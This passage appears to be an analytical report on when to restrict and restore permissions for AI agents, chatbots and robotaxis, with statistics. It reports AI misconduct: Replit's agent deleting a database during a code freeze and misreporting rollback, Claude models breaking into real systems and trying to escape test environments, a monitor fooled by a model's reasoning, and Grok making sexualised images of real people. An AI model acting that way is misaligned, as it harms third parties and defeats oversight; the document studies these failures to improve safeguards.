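5. If the agent ignored an instruction, find every other place where an instruction is the only safeguard, and add a technical limit there.

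The last step covers more than the action that failed, because some failures predict behavior on other tasks better than successes do. An agent that ignores a ban on deleting data may well ignore a ban on sending e-mails, but never having sent a bad e-mail doesn't show that an agent can be trusted with a database.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a service for building apps with AI, deleted a database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, according to posts quoted by SFist (2025). The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). The app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

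Replit had used the same database for previews, testing and production. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent touching their code. NDTV reported that he promised a refund and an investigation as well. According to Replit's current documentation, the databases are still separate, with development and production running on different providers' systems.

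Separating the databases was the strongest of these measures because an agent working on a development database can destroy only development data, even if it ignores instructions. The planning mode is weaker because it protects only people who remember to switch it on. None of the measures makes the agent more likely to respect a freeze, so a customer who later gives it access to production data would need separate evidence that it will.

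### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon cloud service, suffered an outage while an employee was using Kiro, the company's coding agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling the outage "user error, not AI error". Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but the employee had broader permissions than expected. Amazon later introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

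Amazon is right that too much access is dangerous with any tool. But an agent that works through an employee's account can presumably use whatever access the employee has, and it can act much faster. Requiring a second person to approve production access is sensible because it guards against mistakes by both people and agents.

A second dispute began in March 2026, when Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. In its own reply, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and said that only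 one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. The Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the briefing note, reported that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting (Fortune, 2026).

It is therefore unclear whether Amazon ever planned the rule. According to Amazon, the one AI-related outage happened after an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, stricter limits on the tool's actions would not have prevented the outage, because a person made the change. Letting an agent only propose changes is safe if the people who carry them out check them first. A senior engineer asked to approve the change might have caught the mistake, but only if they had checked the advice against a newer source.

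### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests and later resumed them in parts, though this case involves tests of its models rather than a product in use. During exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target, some of them broke into real companies' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, the day it found the first signs of the break-ins, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026).

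Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what changed before the tests resumed. For its own tests, the company

- added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person
- moved high-risk tests to better isolated systems
- searched the records of recent tests for similar problems.

Anthropic asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check this before every test, state clearly what the model may attack, and watch each run live. By August 31 both kinds of test were running again. It had also paused some of its riskier training, and part of that was still on hold until there was a manual review or a better monitor. This seems a good way to restore permissions, since the safer activities could resume before the most dangerous ones.

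The tests resumed before Anthropic had finished working out why the models behaved as they did. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In its September assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. One model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, which Anthropic had initially found encouraging. But when researchers reran the model from points in that session, it usually continued the attack.

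Resuming was still defensible, because the new safeguards don't depend on the model's good judgement. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly sealed. The same reasoning wouldn't justify giving these models unsupervised access to real systems, where the model's judgement is one of the safeguards. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

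### Proposals for losing and regaining permissions

These companies chose their limits case by case. Several recent papers propose general rules, most of which make it easier for an agent to lose permissions than to regain them.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, base their rule on how often people have to correct an agent. They divide its work on each skill into windows of equal size and calculate

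correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct ÷ outputs in the window

To move up a level, the agent must meet all of these conditions:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier
- the rate is also at or below a fixed limit
- if the operator has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs in the window reach the required score
- a person authorises the promotion.

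The windows can't overlap, so one lucky stretch doesn't count twice. Suppose each window contains 50 outputs, the limit is 5%, and people correct 12, 9, 6 and then 2 outputs in successive windows. The correction rate falls from 24% to 4%, and a person may promote the agent. If the rate later rises above a separate limit, or the agent's work differs too much from what it has handled before, the system demotes it automatically.

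Under the first condition, an agent that never needs a correction can't be promoted, because its corrections can't fall below zero. But three windows after a disastrous one, almost any result counts as an improvement. The fixed limit is more useful for deciding which agents to promote. At the top level, people step in only for exceptions, so they will record few corrections even if the agent gets worse. The automatic demotion may then never trigger unless someone keeps checking a sample of the agent's work.

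*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes basing an agent's permissions more on proof that its work was checked. The study covered 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. An estimated 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, and 58% of these had no check between the edit and the mark. Under the proposed permission levels, agents could build on one another's work without step-by-step approval only if at least 95% of claims that an item was complete had proof of a check. An agent would lose its level automatically if its results got worse. But the prototype records only that a check ran, not whether the code passed, so it isn't yet fit for deciding when to promote an agent.

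*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's permissions to evidence that still applies to current conditions. An agent can therefore lose permissions without having changed or made a mistake. For example, a trading agent tested only in calm markets could be limited to making recommendations during a market crash. The system gives each set of permissions a version number and rejects actions approved under an old version. Operators should cancel unused approvals when they demote an agent. Otherwise, a deletion approved in the morning could run in the afternoon, after the agent has lost the right to delete.

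Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add a ceiling that no record of good work can raise:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions in both sets. The system can always reduce permissions below the ceiling, but it needs specified evidence to increase them, and only the user can issue a new ceiling. These rules guard against an attacker who controls an agent and could make it behave perfectly until it earns more access. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay under the ceiling, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly judges what each one could do.

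Jarmak proposes promoting an agent one level at a time within each action class, after a power analysis. A power analysis calculates how many observations a team needs to detect a difference that would change its decision. Irreversible actions with wide effects would always need a person's approval.

| Proposal | When the agent loses permissions | When it can gain them | What the authors have tested |
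|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | People correct it too often, or its work becomes unfamiliar | Corrections are rare and falling, and a person agrees | Quality scoring on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, but not the promotion rule |
| Khan and Kumar K S | A measure such as the share of unchecked edits becomes too high | Its results meet the targets for the next level | How often agents' work went unchecked in 45 sessions, but not the levels |
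| Shajari | The evidence no longer fits the conditions | New or restored evidence supports it | Losing and regaining permissions in simulated trading |
| Zhang and Zhang | At any time | Specified evidence supports it, up to the ceiling | Nothing in practice, though they give a mathematical proof |
| Jarmak | A change of model or prompt reopens the decision | Enough good outcomes in the same action class | No trial of the promotion scheme, which draws on other people's studies |

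Little in the table supports adopting any of these rules unchanged. The ceiling and the cancelling of old approvals are still probably worth copying, because they take little effort and don't rely on predicting how the agent will behave. An operator could also add a cool-down, meaning a minimum wait between a demotion and the next promotion. This would stop an agent from switching back and forth between permission levels when its correction rate hovers around the limit, but the wait wouldn't be evidence that anything had improved.

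### Separate evidence for each action class

Suppose an agent has asked 200 times to read customer data, and a reviewer has approved every request without changes. If the reviewer checked properly, the true share of bad read requests is probably below about 1.5%. But the agent hasn't deleted anything, so these requests can't show whether it would delete a record that it should keep. Read requests could reveal that an agent often picks the wrong customer, which would matter for deletions too.

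Combining the two classes can hide a serious problem. Suppose the agent then proposes ten deletions, and the reviewer rejects three because they would destroy the wrong records. The agent's overall approval rate is 207 out of 210, or 98.6%, but its approval rate for deletions is only 70%. The combined record would still pass the test in an article Jarmak cites, which suggests promoting an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Jarmak notes that no measurement supports this figure.

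A power analysis suggests that testing whether an agent makes few enough wrong deletions could take years. Suppose the operator could accept one wrong deletion in 1,000 but not one in 100. An agent that gets one in 100 wrong has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 deletions, so the operator might require 299 in a row without a mistake. At two deletions a week, that would take almost three years, and even an agent that gets only one in 1,000 wrong would have a 26% chance of failing the test.

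Jarmak concludes that an agent can't earn autonomy from its own record if dangerous failures are too rare for the operator to observe enough of them. Changing what the action does would be more practical. For example, the agent could hide records for 30 days before the system erases them. A wrong deletion would then usually be reversible, and the operator could accept a higher error rate.

An agent may handle an approved request differently the next time it receives it. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) gave several models 42 tasks three times each, in which the models had to turn questions into database queries. Depending on the model, the answers disagreed across runs on 38% to 74% of the tasks.

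### When reviewers stop looking

A low correction rate can mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that its reviewers rarely notice them:

recorded correction rate = true error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

If 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, they correct 9% of the outputs. After months of routine approvals, they might catch only 20% of the errors, and the correction rate would fall to 2%. The agent would appear much better and would now qualify for promotion under a 5% limit on corrections, even though it had not changed.

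Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors from time to time. If reviewers catch 4 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss most of the real ones as well, so a recorded correction rate of 2% suggests a true error rate of about 10%. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones and numerous enough to give a useful estimate. The operator must also remove any that reviewers miss before the agent acts on them.

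Their second paper lists warning signs that are easier to collect: reviewers approve within seconds, never open the evidence, or reject nothing for three months. In that system, these signs stop automatic approval of new shortcuts for the skill concerned. Jarmak adds that an agent shouldn't be promoted if people approve more of its proposals without changes but have to undo more of them later. A reviewer's edits also matter, because if someone approves every query only after correcting which customer it applies to, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent would have been wrong every time on its own.

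Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions with an AI's help. Steps that forced participants to think before accepting the AI's advice reduced their overreliance, while explanations of the advice did not. Because participants liked the most effective steps least, an operator should save such steps for dangerous actions. For example, a reviewer might have to name the database that a deletion will affect before the approve button appears.

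Automated reviewers can fail too. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of its most worrying incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning treated the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. For decisions about permissions, it would be wise for at least one reviewer not to see the agent's justification.

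### After a model upgrade

An agent's record describes the model, prompt and tools that produced it. After an upgrade, the agent may keep its name, account and permissions, but a different model uses them. Weber and Taneja's second paper treats a move to a new model as a demotion, because the earlier comparison tests no longer apply. Zhang and Zhang are less strict and would keep a permission in place after the kinds of change that the user accepted in advance, but suspend it after any other.

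Anthropic's September tests show why an upgrade matters. The company simulated several situations that might tempt a model to break rules and measured how often each model broke them.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% of runs | 48% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |

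The upgrade from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 seems to have made one kind of behaviour worse and another better, so a single safety score could have hidden both changes. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns against using them to rank its models precisely. But they are a good reason to check each action class again.

When an operator replaces an agent's model, it can run the old requests, including those that reviewers corrected or rejected, on the new model in a test copy of the system. If the results are good, permissions to read and to edit in a test environment could return to their previous levels within a day. Changes to production data should need approval for longer, since old requests may not trigger the new model's particular mistakes.

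A change of task can matter as much as a change of model. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing code to publishing it. Its model and tools may stay the same, but its mistakes now affect other people, so permission for the first task shouldn't extend to the second.

Frequent upgrades also make it harder for an agent to build a track record on rare actions. If an operator changes the model every three months and the agent makes two deletions a week, each version will make about 26 deletions, far fewer than the 299 in the earlier example. The operator should plan to have a person approve every irreversible deletion.

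## Testing whether a restriction lowered the risk

Incidents usually become rarer after an operator restricts a system. The system may have become safer, but other explanations are often at least as likely. It may be doing less, the month before the restriction may have been unusually bad, or people may have moved the dangerous activity to a product that nobody is watching.

### Fewer incidents with the same incident rate

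Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 2 million miles a month and has 20 incidents, or 10 per million miles. The operator halves the fleet, which then drives 1 million miles a month and has 10 incidents. Ten fewer incidents a month is a benefit, but the rate is still 10 per million miles, so a passenger's risk on a given trip hasn't changed. Cruise's fleet reduction in August 2023 was this kind of cut.

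Removing the most dangerous part of the scope gives a more misleading result. Suppose the cars drove 0.6 million of the original 2 million miles at night and had 12 of their 20 incidents then.

| | Miles (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, before any cut | 1.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Night, before any cut | 0.6 | 12 | 20 |
| Day and night, before any cut | 2.0 | 20 | 10 |
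| Whole service with half the fleet | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole service without night driving | 1.4 | 8 | 5.7 |

Ending night driving lowers the overall rate from 10 to 5.7 per million, although the software hasn't changed and daytime trips are as risky as before. The rate falls only because it no longer includes the riskiest miles. This effect can hide worsening daytime safety. If daytime incidents had risen from 8 to 12 in the same month, the overall rate would still have fallen from 10 to 8.6 per million.

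The operator can truthfully advertise that its service now has fewer incidents per mile, but if night driving resumes with the same software, the rate will presumably return to 20 per million miles.

### Falls that would have happened anyway

Operators tend to restrict a system after a bad month, and a bad month is partly bad luck. Suppose a chatbot causes 4 serious incidents a month on average, and its operator restricts it after any month with 8 or more. If the incidents are independent, chance alone produces such a month about once in 20. These months average 8.7 incidents, but the operator should expect 4 the next month even without a restriction. A restriction that has no effect will therefore appear, on average, to cut incidents by more than half. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

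Road-safety researchers know the problem well, because authorities often redesign a junction after a run of crashes there. The Canadian engineer Ezra Hauer helped to establish the usual remedy, the empirical Bayes method. It estimates how many incidents to expect at a site by combining the site's own record with the average of similar sites:

expected incidents = w × average of similar sites + (1 − w) × the site's own count

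w = 1 ÷ (1 + V ÷ average of similar sites)

V is the variance of the sites' true averages, or how much the sites differ apart from chance. If incidents are independent, V is roughly the variance of the recorded counts minus their mean.

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in many cities of similar size. The cities average 4 incidents a month, and the variance of their counts is 6, so V is 2 and w is ⅔. If a city had 9 incidents last month, its expected count for next month is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 9, or about 5.7. If the company restricts its service there and the city then has 5 incidents, the estimated effect of the restriction is a fall of about 0.7, not 4, and even that could easily be luck.

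The method needs a group of similar sites, which a company with one product in one market doesn't have. Such a company can at least compare the month after the restriction with the whole previous year. Both approaches can mislead if the fault is new. If last week's update caused the 9 incidents, the record from before the update is a poor basis for estimating what would have happened without the restriction. A company that relied on it would wrongly attribute most of the rise to bad luck.

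### Displacement and leaks

Displacement happens when people respond to a restriction by moving the activity to another product, driver or hour. In the earlier example, ending night driving prevented 12 robotaxi incidents a month. Suppose customers now drive themselves for half of those 0.6 million miles, and have 30 incidents per million miles. That adds 9 incidents, so the net reduction is only 3. If they drove all of the miles themselves, there would be 18 incidents, 6 more than before the restriction. The robotaxi company's statistics would show a reduction of 12 in both cases, because they don't include incidents in customers' own cars.

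Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displacement after MrDeepfakes, a large website for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in May 2025. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images a week earlier. The researchers followed three other websites for 48 weeks. They used synthetic control to estimate, from activity in each site's other pornography categories, how much fake imagery people would have shared there if neither the closure nor the vote had happened. Activity involving fake images rose above the estimates on all three sites.

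This is good evidence that the material didn't disappear, but it doesn't show whether the total went up or down, because the comparison leaves out what was lost when MrDeepfakes closed. On one of the three sites, activity began to rise before either the closure or the vote, so something else probably contributed. The two events were also too close together to separate their effects.

A restriction leaks when the forbidden use continues despite it. To measure a leak, an operator has to count attempts as well as successes. Suppose users make 1,000 forbidden requests a week and 50 get through. A month later, publicity about the incident has faded, and users make only 200 such requests a week, of which 20 get through. Harmful outputs have fallen by 60%, but the share of attempts that succeed has risen from 5% to 10%.

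### Grok's image editing in January 2026

In December 2025, growing numbers of people on the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. On January 9 the company limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which shut out the vast majority of users, according to Fortune (2026). On January 14 it announced that it had also blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis", even for subscribers, and had blocked the generation of such pictures where they are illegal, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, according to The New York Times (2026).

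The number of harmful images is the product of three factors:

sexualised images = image requests × share of requests that seek them × share of those that Grok fulfils

Limiting the feature to subscribers mainly affects the first factor, and the January 14 block affects the third. The second can fall without either restriction, for example if a fad passes or users begin to fear prosecution.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) has the best before-and-after comparison. Verified users made 22% of Grok's images on X before January 9 and nearly all of them afterwards. If verified users kept making images at the same rate and nobody subscribed just to continue, the first restriction removed about 78% of the images without making Grok refuse anything.

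AI Forensics also found that 53% of the images in a sample from late December showed people in minimal attire, and that this share fell below 10% by January 13–14. A filter is a plausible cause of such a steep fall. But the second sample is from the day of X's announcement and the day before, so if X's measures caused the fall, they were working before X announced them. The share could also have fallen because subscribers wanted different pictures from other users, or because the fad was fading.

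Tests of the chatbot gave a much worse result. Nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the people in sexualised or humiliating poses, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so a stricter filter was clearly possible.

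These results don't contradict those of AI Forensics. The reporters measured only the third factor, using prompts designed to test it, and found that Grok's public account no longer produced images in such large numbers.

In the largest later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and examined about 50,000 in which it had generated an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person confirmed that in 1,526 a user had asked for a sexualised image and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the conversations examined, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

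| Source | Product and dates | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Grok on X, December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics | Grok on X, January 13–14 | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Reuters, in Irish Examiner | Grok chatbot, January 14–16 | Test prompts that Grok fulfilled | 82% |
| Reuters, in Irish Examiner | Grok chatbot, January 27–28 | Test prompts that Grok fulfilled | 67% |
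| Fontana and colleagues | Grok on X, February 19 to March 27 | Image conversations with a confirmed sexualised image | About 3% |

The 53% in the first row and the 3% in the last measure different things, so they don't show a fall. For example, a picture of an invented person in a swimsuit could count towards the first figure but not the last. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and state that they can't tell whether the problem grew or shrank.

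Their data do suggest how sexualised requests got past the restriction. X's announcement had named bikinis, and only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations involved a switch to swimwear. But 54.1% involved some other sexualised change of outfit, or a swimsuit among other changes, and many users asked for small alterations such as an open shirt or see-through fabric. Soon after the announcement, The New York Times had found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A restriction on particular garments was probably too easy to get around. A limit on individual users might have helped, since nine people accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

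In June, a WIRED investigation found that Grok still hosted sexualised fakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This is weaker evidence that the restriction was letting new images through than a fresh test would be, because a picture that is still online may predate the restriction. By October, the British regulator Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

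### How three governments decided to restore Grok

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks. None of them seems to have published test results.

The Philippines lifted its ban on Grok the fastest. The ban began on January 16 and ended on January 21, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). The country's cybercrime agency had announced that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", as quoted in Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Two days later, Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) described tighter limits on prompts about real people, a much smaller change than ending image manipulation. An official told the newspaper that the agency had checked the safeguards and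 was satisfied, but the article doesn't describe the check.

Malaysia's regulator lifted its block on Grok on January 23, two days after meeting X. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator relied on X's confirmation that it had put the required measures in place. The regulator didn't say what those measures were, according to Channels TV, so outsiders couldn't check whether they worked.

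Indonesia restored access on February 1 after X sent a letter listing its safeguards and promising to obey Indonesian law. Werner (2026), in *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance*, reports that the ministry planned to keep testing the safeguards and might reimpose the block. Indonesia's decision was the most careful of the three, although the ministry planned to do this testing after it restored access.

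Reuters ran its second round of tests after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access to Grok but before Indonesia had. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, and X applied some limits only in certain countries, so Grok might have refused the same prompts in Kuala Lumpur. Each government could have checked this with little effort by running a fixed set of prompts from a local connection, on X, in the app and on the website. Running the same prompts before the block would have given it a baseline for comparison.

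### The evidence that a restriction removes

A fleet that no longer drives at night collects no data on how each new software release would perform at night. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. Bail is a standard example, because courts can observe whether released defendants return for trial but not whether detained defendants would have.

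Results from the part of the deployment that stays open are a poor substitute for results from the restricted part. Suppose an update lowers the fleet's daytime rate from 5.7 to 3 incidents per million miles. If the update only helped the cameras cope with low sun, the night rate could still be 20, rather than falling in proportion to about 10.5.

The same difficulty applies to Grok. The study by Fontana and colleagues covers a period when only subscribers could generate images through the public account, so we can't use its figure of 3% to predict what would happen if X readmitted the users who had made 78% of the images.

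An operator can still collect some evidence about a restricted activity by continuing it in a safer form. For example, a robotaxi company that has suspended night rides can keep driving at night with a specialist behind the wheel. The specialist will prevent many of the crashes that the company wants to count, so engineers have to replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done. They should also match the test routes to the ones customers used, because testing on only a few quiet streets would underestimate the risk.

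Shadow mode suits a chatbot better than a car, at least for the first message of a conversation. Reviewers can grade the chatbot's answers to a sample of the blocked requests, since they can recognise a bad answer without anyone acting on it. With a car, shadow mode can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a manoeuvre the car never made.

If the failure is mild and easy to undo, the operator can also let a small share of the restricted use continue. That share has to be chosen at random, because an operator that admits only its most trusted customers will learn mainly about them. This method would be indefensible for sexualised pictures of real people, because every picture the system produces harms someone.

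### Comparisons that can show an effect

The simplest sound comparison is between incident rates under the same conditions before and after the restriction. In the robotaxi example, daytime driving had 5.7 incidents per million miles both before and after, which correctly shows no improvement. For a chatbot, the equivalent comparison covers the same kinds of request from the same groups of users.

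Matching the conditions doesn't remove the effects of luck, the season or a software update that arrived in the same week. Staggering the restriction across cities or user groups helps account for many of these effects. Suppose a company lowers its cars' top speed in five cities on March 1 and in five similar cities on May 1. By April, the rate in the first group has fallen from 12 to 7 incidents per million miles. In the second group, which still has the old limit, it has fallen from 11 to 9. The first group's rate would probably have fallen by about 2 without the restriction, so the restriction accounts for about 3 of the drop of 5.

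The company should choose at random which cities to restrict first. If it starts with those that have just had their worst month, regression to the mean will make the restriction look more effective than it is. It also has to keep the groups separate, since moving idle cars from the first group to the second would change the incident rate in both. Delaying a restriction to create a comparison group is unacceptable if the fault could kill someone. In that case the company should apply the restriction everywhere at once, and can stagger the reopening instead.

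Outside observers are valuable because an operator has an interest in the answer. For instance, a school district can count how often driverless cars illegally pass its buses. But outsiders often can't get the data they need. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for access under an EU law meant to help researchers study such risks, and X refused. They then used ten of their own accounts to sample Grok's public replies. The sample excluded private use and 1,436 conversations whose images they could no longer retrieve. X's own reports didn't provide a baseline either. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the company's three annual risk reports assessed Grok.

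Everyone also has to use the same definition of an incident throughout. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of likely children in a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated a total of 23,338, The Decoder reported. Vergnolle cites the group for "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a legal category that may differ from the one the group used. Sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so it is not a minimum. If a regulator used one definition before a restriction and the other after it, it could find a change that never happened.

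The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. After a scandal, users report more of what they see and staff search the logs more thoroughly, so recorded incidents can rise while the true number falls. Running the same test prompts, or reviewing a random sample of the same size each week, avoids most of this problem.

### Why operators should often cut first

An operator doesn't need any of these comparisons to justify an urgent restriction. Halving the fleet in the first example prevents about 10 incidents in the first month, even though each mile is as dangerous as before. A staggered trial might take months to produce a clear result, and people would be hurt in the meantime. When the operator weighs the prevented harm against the lost use, it should subtract any harm that the restriction shifts elsewhere.

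Some effects of a restriction are certain without statistics. A robotaxi kept off the road at night can't crash at night, and an agent without the password to a database can't delete that database. The operator then needs data only on what people do instead and on whether the restricted activity still happens.

An operator can reasonably halve its fleet of self-driving cars because it expects half as many miles to produce half as many incidents. If incidents then fall from 20 to 10, it should describe the drop as the result of less driving, not as proof that the problem is solved. If it puts the other half of the fleet back on the road with the same software, it should expect 20 incidents again.

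## Showing that the fault has been corrected

In June 2026 Waymo installed new software meant to keep its robotaxis out of freeway construction zones, but in October they were driving into closed lanes again. An operator that wants a restriction lifted has to show that its repair works, and it can't do that by pointing to a period without incidents while the restriction was in place.

### What a restoration request has to prove

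Suppose a clinic's chatbot told a parent to give a six-year-old an adult dose of a painkiller, and the clinic then stopped it from answering any questions about doses. To justify restoring that feature, the clinic would have to show five things.

1. It has found the cause. The engineers suspect that the chatbot loses track of a patient's age if the parent gave it several messages earlier. They move the age into the last message, and the dose comes out right. They move it back, and the error returns. This is much better evidence than an explanation that merely fits the incident, since several explanations usually do.
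2. The change addresses that cause. The software now stores the age separately and shows it to the model with every question. A filter that blocked large doses would also have stopped the original answer, but the chatbot would still confuse ages whenever the dose was smaller.
3. The change works on new variants of the failure. Other parents will write "my first-grader", give a weight instead of an age, or ask about two children at once.
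4. Nothing else has become worse. The chatbot might now assume that a parent with a headache is asking on behalf of the child, and recommend too little.
5. Every running copy has the change. The clinic may have updated its website but forgotten its phone app.

A request can look strong on each point and still be weak overall. If the clinic is 90% sure of each of the five points, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure of all five, it would have to be about 98% sure of each.

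An operator can sometimes manage without knowing what caused a fault, for instance while an agent has no password for the database it damaged. But restoring the agent's scope often means giving back that access, and then the cause matters again.

### What each kind of test can show

Engineers usually begin with a replay, feeding the recorded inputs from the incident to the repaired software. As with a rollback, they should first check that the faulty version fails the same test. A replay is easy to run and uses real data, but for a car it is accurate only briefly. Suppose the original car drove past a row of cones at a steady 65 mph, and the repaired software brakes at 10 feet per second per second. The repaired car would be 20 feet behind the original after two seconds and 80 feet behind after four, yet the recording still shows the view from the original car. The replay can therefore show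 whether the software detected the cones and began to brake, but not where the car would have ended up. For an agent, engineers also need a copy of the files and databases as they were during the incident, because each of the agent's steps depends on what it finds in them.

A simulation responds to what the software does, so it can continue past the point where a replay is no longer valid. Engineers can also vary details such as the spacing of the cones, the light, the speed and the position of a nearby truck. Six details with four settings each give 4,096 scenes, far more than engineers could practically stage on a road.

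The pass rate will overstate how well the repair works if the engineers tuned it on the same scenes. A repair might pass 98% of the scenes used in development but only 85% of those the team had never seen, and the 85% is the better estimate of how it will perform on the road. Ideally, somebody outside the team chooses the unseen scenes. The mix of scenes also matters. If a repair fails in only 5 of 100 simulated layouts, but those five account for 40% of real closures, the car will get 40% of closures wrong. A simulation also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, so engineers should check that the faulty software fails in the simulation too.

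On a closed course, engineers send a real car towards real cones, which tests the cameras, computers and brakes together. Each run takes time and staff, so a team might try dozens of layouts but not thousands. The team also can't safely recreate dense traffic at full speed. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a complete copy of the customer's system filled with invented data.

Shadow mode, with a person driving, is good for finding false alarms, such as braking for cones on the hard shoulder when every lane is open. It is less useful for testing the original failure, because a sensible human driver rarely gets into the situation that caused it. Some of Waymo's cars entered closed lanes because their software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. If a human driver slows down early, the software may never have to choose between the hazard and the cones.

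Supervised operation is the closest to the restored service, but each takeover leaves it unclear whether the car would have stopped by itself. A company's report that its cars met 500 closures and entered none would mean much less if specialists had taken over at 200 of them. Help from remote staff can hide failures in the same way, so the company should report both kinds of intervention.

| Test | Evidence about the cause | Evidence about new variants | Evidence about side effects |
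|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Strong, if engineers can switch the fault on and off | Little | Little, unless they also replay ordinary trips |
| Simulation | Good, if the old software fails as it did on the road | Strong for variants that somebody thought of | Good for known hazards |
| Closed course | Good for faults in sensors, brakes or other hardware | A few layouts | A few layouts |
| Shadow mode | Weak | Whatever the human driver happens to meet | Strong for false alarms |
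| Supervised operation | Weak | Whatever the car happens to meet | Strong, apart from what takeovers hide |

None of these tests can show that every running copy has the change. Each car or server therefore has to report its version, and the operator has to withhold the restored task from any copy that reports the wrong version or none. At Knight Capital, nobody knew that one of eight servers had missed an update.

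### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

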